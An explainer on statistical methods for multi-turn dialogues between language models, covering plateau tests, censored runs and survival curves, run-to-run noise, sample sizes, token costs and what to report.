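Suppose an experimenter plans runs of 100 turns. They make eight pilot runs of 300 turns at the lowest temperature and eight at the highest, because either could be slower to settle, as the two-state model showed. In each run, they measure the embedding distance from that run's opening. Before looking at the results, they decide that a change of less than 0.05 over the second half of a pilot is too small to matter.

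For each pilot, the experimenter fits a straight line to turns 151 to 300 and multiplies its slope by 150 to get the change over that half. The experimenter then calculates an average and an interval from the eight changes at each temperature. Each run contributes only one number, so the similarity between neighboring turns doesn't inflate the sample size. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers.

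| Average change | Standard deviation between runs | 90% interval | Slope significant at 5%? | Plateau supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.017 to 0.037 | No | Yes |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.037 to 0.097 | No | No |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.033 | Yes | Yes |

The explainer *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* sets out the rule that the whole 90 percent interval must lie inside the range of changes too small to matter, here −0.05 to 0.05. In the second row, the slope is not significant, but the distance could still be rising by almost 0.10. In the third row, the runs are still moving, but too little to matter.

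A nonsignificant slope is weak evidence that a dialogue has settled, because small, noisy experiments are the most likely to produce one. With three erratic runs, almost any dialogue would seem to have settled. Dixon and Pechmann make the same argument about wildlife counts in *A statistical test to show negligible trend* (2005). They reverse the usual test, so that the researcher assumes a trend and needs evidence to reject it. They propose calling a trend negligible if it is slower than the rate at which a population would halve or double in 20 years. Of four amphibian populations, only one showed significant evidence of a negligible trend.

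An average can also be flat because half the runs are rising and half are falling, so the experimenter should check how each run changes too. A plateau doesn't rule out a sudden change later. If eight pilots run for 150 turns each and none leaves its theme, the chance of leaving could still be as high as 0.25 percent per turn, the 95 percent upper limit from 1,200 turns without a departure. At that rate, runs would stay on their theme for an average of only 400 turns.

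### Why the pilots have to be long

Researchers who simulate molecules have a similar problem. Their simulations start from an unrepresentative arrangement of atoms, so they have to decide how much of the beginning to discard. *Robust Automated Truncation Point Selection for Molecular Simulations* (Clark, Cole and Michel, 2024) compares automatic methods for choosing the cutoff, using artificial data with known correct answers, modeled on five real systems.

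They also tested the methods on only the first 0.2 nanoseconds of each series, when nearly all the data were still unrepresentative. For four of the five systems, every method typically discarded less than a quarter of this data and kept the rest as if it had settled. A measure that drifts slowly enough looks flat over a short stretch, so a 30-turn dialogue would look settled if its theme took 300 turns to develop.

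Intervals calculated from a single run were also unreliable. In a system where neighboring values were strongly correlated, 95 percent intervals contained the true average 44 percent of the time with a method that ignored the correlation, and 71 percent of the time with the best method. *Automated Adaptive Absolute Binding Free Energy Calculations*, an earlier study by the same group, found that comparing several replicate runs was more reliable. That method removed the clear initial drift in two systems and rarely discarded data when no drift was visible.

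### Setting the length and extending some runs

A limit of 100 turns may be too short even if the slowest of eight pilots settles by turn 90. A new run with the same settings has a one-in-nine chance of being slower than all eight pilots, so in an experiment with 240 runs, about 27 may not have settled by turn 90.

The experimenter can check the 100-turn limit by continuing two randomly chosen runs from each condition to turn 200, which is 24 runs for 12 conditions. If none of them changes category between turns 100 and 200, the share of all runs that would change is probably below 12 percent. The choice has to be random because the runs that seem worth continuing are likely to be unusual.

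Kaplanski's experiment shows what can go wrong without an extension. He counted the loops that jumped to a new cluster when the script inserted a passage and were in that cluster at the end. At step 29, with full history, 51 percent of loops did so after an insertion of 1,500 tokens, 31 percent after 2,000 and 40 percent after 3,000. The figure for 2,000 tokens is 14.3 percentage points below the average of the other two, as though a passage of that length had a less lasting effect than a shorter or longer one.

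When Kaplanski continued the loops to step 79, the dip shrank by 73 percent, from −0.143 to −0.039. Most of the change came from the 2,000-token loops, whose share rose to 46 percent. A theory based on the results at step 29 would have explained an effect that had largely disappeared by step 79.

It is less clear whether the dip disappeared completely. It shrank to −0.044 by step 60 but was −0.086 at step 70. The 95 percent interval at step 79 runs from −0.158 to 0.068, which includes both zero and the original −0.143. Kaplanski also designed the extension after seeing the dip. A direct estimate of how much the dip changed within the same loops would be better evidence than two separate intervals.

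The size of the dip also depended on how many clusters he sorted the texts into. It was −0.140 with 12 clusters, −0.040 with 32, and about zero with three. An experimenter who chose the number of clusters after seeing the results could have reported a clear dip or none.

### Runs that have not converged by the end

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports 50 dialogues between two models, each starting from a different seed sentence and lasting 50 messages. In 35 dialogues, the models began repeating each other before the end, some early and some only in the last few exchanges. The other 15 had not converged when the script stopped.

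Statisticians call those 15 runs censored because we know only that each one takes more than 50 messages to converge. Leaving them out, or recording them as converging at message 50, would make convergence look faster than it is. Treating them as dialogues that never converge would make it look slower.

A survival curve uses what is known about each run. It gives the share of runs that have not yet converged at each turn, and the usual estimate is the Kaplan–Meier formula:

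$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of runs still under observation and not yet converged when period j starts, and $d_j$ is the number that converge during that period. A censored run counts in $n_j$ only until it stops. In this invented example, 20 runs have a limit of 100 turns, but five stop early because of server errors.

| Turns | Unconverged runs at the start | Converge | Stop unconverged | Estimated share unconverged at the end |
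|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 26–50 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 × 9/12 = 0.60 |
| 51–75 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 × 6/8 = 0.45 |
| 76–100 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.45 × 5/6 = 0.375 |

An estimated 62.5 percent of runs converge within 100 turns. Counting all the censored runs as not converging would give 10 of 20, or 50 percent. Dropping the five that stopped early would give 10 of 15, or 67 percent, which is too high because those five had already lasted at least 25 turns without converging.

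The formula assumes that the runs that stopped early would have converged at the same rate as the others. This is probably true of runs stopped by server errors. The assumption fails if the experimenter stops runs that look dull, or if runs with long, varied messages reach a token limit first. Runs in which the models end the conversation themselves belong in a separate category.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used survival curves for 84,540 runs of a test based on the Stanford marshmallow experiment. At each of 20 steps, a model could take a small reward and stop, or wait for a larger one. In about 17 percent of runs the model took the small reward, and in more than a third of those it did so at the very start, which a success rate at step 20 would not have shown.

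They also reported the area under the curve, which is the average number of steps before the event, with each run counted only up to the limit. It was 16.5 of 20 steps. For the table above, it would be about 71 of 100 turns if we count each convergence at the end of its period. This average can be calculated even when most runs never converge and there is no median.

Convergence can reverse, but a survival curve records only the first time a dialogue converges. *CulSTAR* (2026), a study of whether chatbots keep to a user's cultural context, addresses this by reporting both the number of relevant turns before the first mistake and the share of all relevant turns without one. For a dialogue between models, the equivalents would be the time until it first reaches a theme and the share of later turns it spends on that theme.

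### How much identical runs differ

The time to convergence also varied in the self-rewriting experiment. In three runs with the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 declared that it had converged after 3, 2 and 10 rewrites. A limit of five rewrites would have stopped the third run before the model declared convergence.

Runs from the same starting text can also end differently. Kaplanski ran 50 starting texts four times each, without inserting anything, in loops that kept only the last 12,000 characters. About 35 percent of pairs of runs from the same text ended in different clusters. The same rate would result if, for every text, 77 percent of runs ended in one cluster and 23 percent in another.

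The noise floor, the disagreement to expect between two runs when nothing has changed, is 35 percent. After a 20-token insertion, roughly a sentence of text, 42 percent of loops ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed one, which is only 7 percentage points above the floor. After a 400-token insertion, 67 percent did, which is 32 points above it.

Kaplanski reports an interval of 31 to 39 percent for the floor, based on 600 pairs. But he counted each pair twice, once in each direction. Four runs of a text form six pairs, so his 50 texts give only 300. With 300 pairs the interval would be about 30 to 40 percent, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because each run belongs to three pairs. Similarly, Kong and colleagues calculated the errors for their distances between runs as if pairs were independent, but with only three runs, one unusual run affects two of the three pairs.

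Comparing pairs of runs is also an insensitive way to detect a difference between settings. Suppose 80 percent of runs reach a theme at temperature 0.7 and 60 percent do at 1.0. Two runs disagree 32 percent of the time if both are at 0.7 and 48 percent if both are at 1.0, for an average of 40 percent. Two runs at different temperatures disagree 44 percent of the time. The difference is only 4 percentage points because it equals the square of the gap between the two shares (0.2² = 0.04). An experimenter with many runs per setting should therefore compare the shares directly and use the noise floor to judge what a single pair can show.

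### How many runs

Five runs are too few to show that a model's conversations nearly always end in gratitude, even if all five do. They support only the claim that the rate is above about 55 percent (a one-sided 95 percent limit), because a theme that appears in 55 percent of runs would still appear in all five about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A sample of 200 runs gives a much narrower range. Consciousness was the main subject in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's 200 conversations, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 66 to 78 percent.

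For a comparison between two settings, a standard approximation gives the number of runs needed at each:

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs with the same settings, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many runs, the experimenter has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d at the 5 percent significance level. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives matching figures for tests of AI agents. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

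In Kong and colleagues' longest dialogues, the distance from the opening had a standard deviation of 0.056 between runs. If the same were true in a comparison of temperatures, detecting a difference of 0.05 would take 20 runs at each temperature. The three runs they used for most comparisons would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.13, two thirds of the average distance. The standard deviation combines five models and may be smaller for a single model, but Kong and colleagues could still have missed effects of a useful size in many of the comparisons where they found none.

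Repeating runs also shows whether a result is reported more precisely than the data support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation that reported scores to three decimal places without any repeated runs, so readers couldn't tell whether another run would produce the same decimals.

### What a crossed experiment costs

A crossed experiment tries every combination of its settings. Three temperatures, two lengths of history and two seed prompts make 12 combinations, or cells. With 20 runs per cell, 100 turns per run and 300 tokens per turn, the 240 runs produce 7.2 million output tokens.

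The input is much larger, because the models reread the conversation before every turn. Suppose the system prompt takes 300 tokens and the seed is too short to matter. The first turn then requires 300 input tokens, the second 600, and the hundredth 30,000:

$$300 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 1{,}515{,}000$$

For 240 runs, this comes to about 364 million input tokens if every run keeps its full history. A sliding window that holds the system prompt and the last 20 turns reduces the input considerably.

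| History | Input tokens per run | Input tokens for 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in every run | 1.52 million | 364 million |
| Last 20 turns in every run | 0.57 million | 136 million |
| Half the runs with each | – | 250 million |

With full history, doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples its input. Sixteen 300-turn pilots would need about 217 million input tokens, and extending 24 of the main runs to turn 200, 12 with each kind of history, would need about 62 million. These checks can cost more than the main experiment, so the budget should include them from the start.

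Limiting each copy's input to a window of recent text may not save money, because many providers charge less for input that begins with the same text as a recent request. With full history, each copy's input starts with everything it read last time, so nearly all of it gets the discount. Once a window is full, its oldest text changes at every turn, so only the system prompt gets the discount. If discounted input costs a tenth of the normal price, a full-history run costs the same as 205,000 full-price tokens, and a windowed run costs the same as 494,000.

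Runs with and without a window are identical until about turn 21, so comparing them at turn 30 would hardly test the window. Once the runs differ, the windowed copies can no longer see the seed prompt, so a difference between the two conditions could come from losing the seed instead of from the shorter history. Keeping the seed visible throughout some of the windowed runs would separate the two explanations.

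A window with a fixed number of tokens holds fewer turns if messages get longer at high temperature, so an apparent effect of temperature could be an effect of memory. Setting the window in turns avoids this. Using the money saved by windowing to make the windowed runs longer would create another confound, unless the experimenter compares both conditions at the same turn.

The crossed design is efficient because each run counts toward the comparisons of temperatures, histories and seeds. With 80 runs at each temperature, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 22 percentage points in how often a theme appears. With 120 runs for each kind of history, it could detect a difference of 18 points. But two individual cells of 20 runs each would have to differ by about 44 points, so the experiment could easily miss an effect of temperature that occurs only with a short history.

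When the budget is too small, dropping one temperature is better than cutting every run to a length at which the pilot runs were still changing. It is also better than shortening only the most expensive model's runs, as Ko and Geiping did.

### What to report

A reader who wants to repeat or interpret the experiment needs the following:

- The exact model version, the provider, the dates of the runs and the reasoning effort.
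- The temperature, top-p, top-k and min-p values, including defaults, the order in which the software applies them, and whether the service really uses them.
- The system prompt, every seed prompt, the participants' names and speaking order, and which participants see the seed.
- What counts as a turn, the maximum message length and the average number of tokens per turn in each condition.
- The history rule, including the size of any window, what the script removes first, whether the seed stays visible, the turn at which text first drops out, and the instructions for any summary or retrieval.
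- The run length, the reason for choosing it, every other stopping rule, and whether the models could end the conversation.
- The number of runs in each condition, with the number that stopped early or that the experimenter excluded, and why.
- The outcome measure, when the experimenter chose it, and the smallest change that matters.
- The interval from the plateau test, the number of censored runs, the disagreement between runs with identical settings, and the results of the extended runs.
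- The complete transcripts, so that others can apply a different measure or continue the dialogues.
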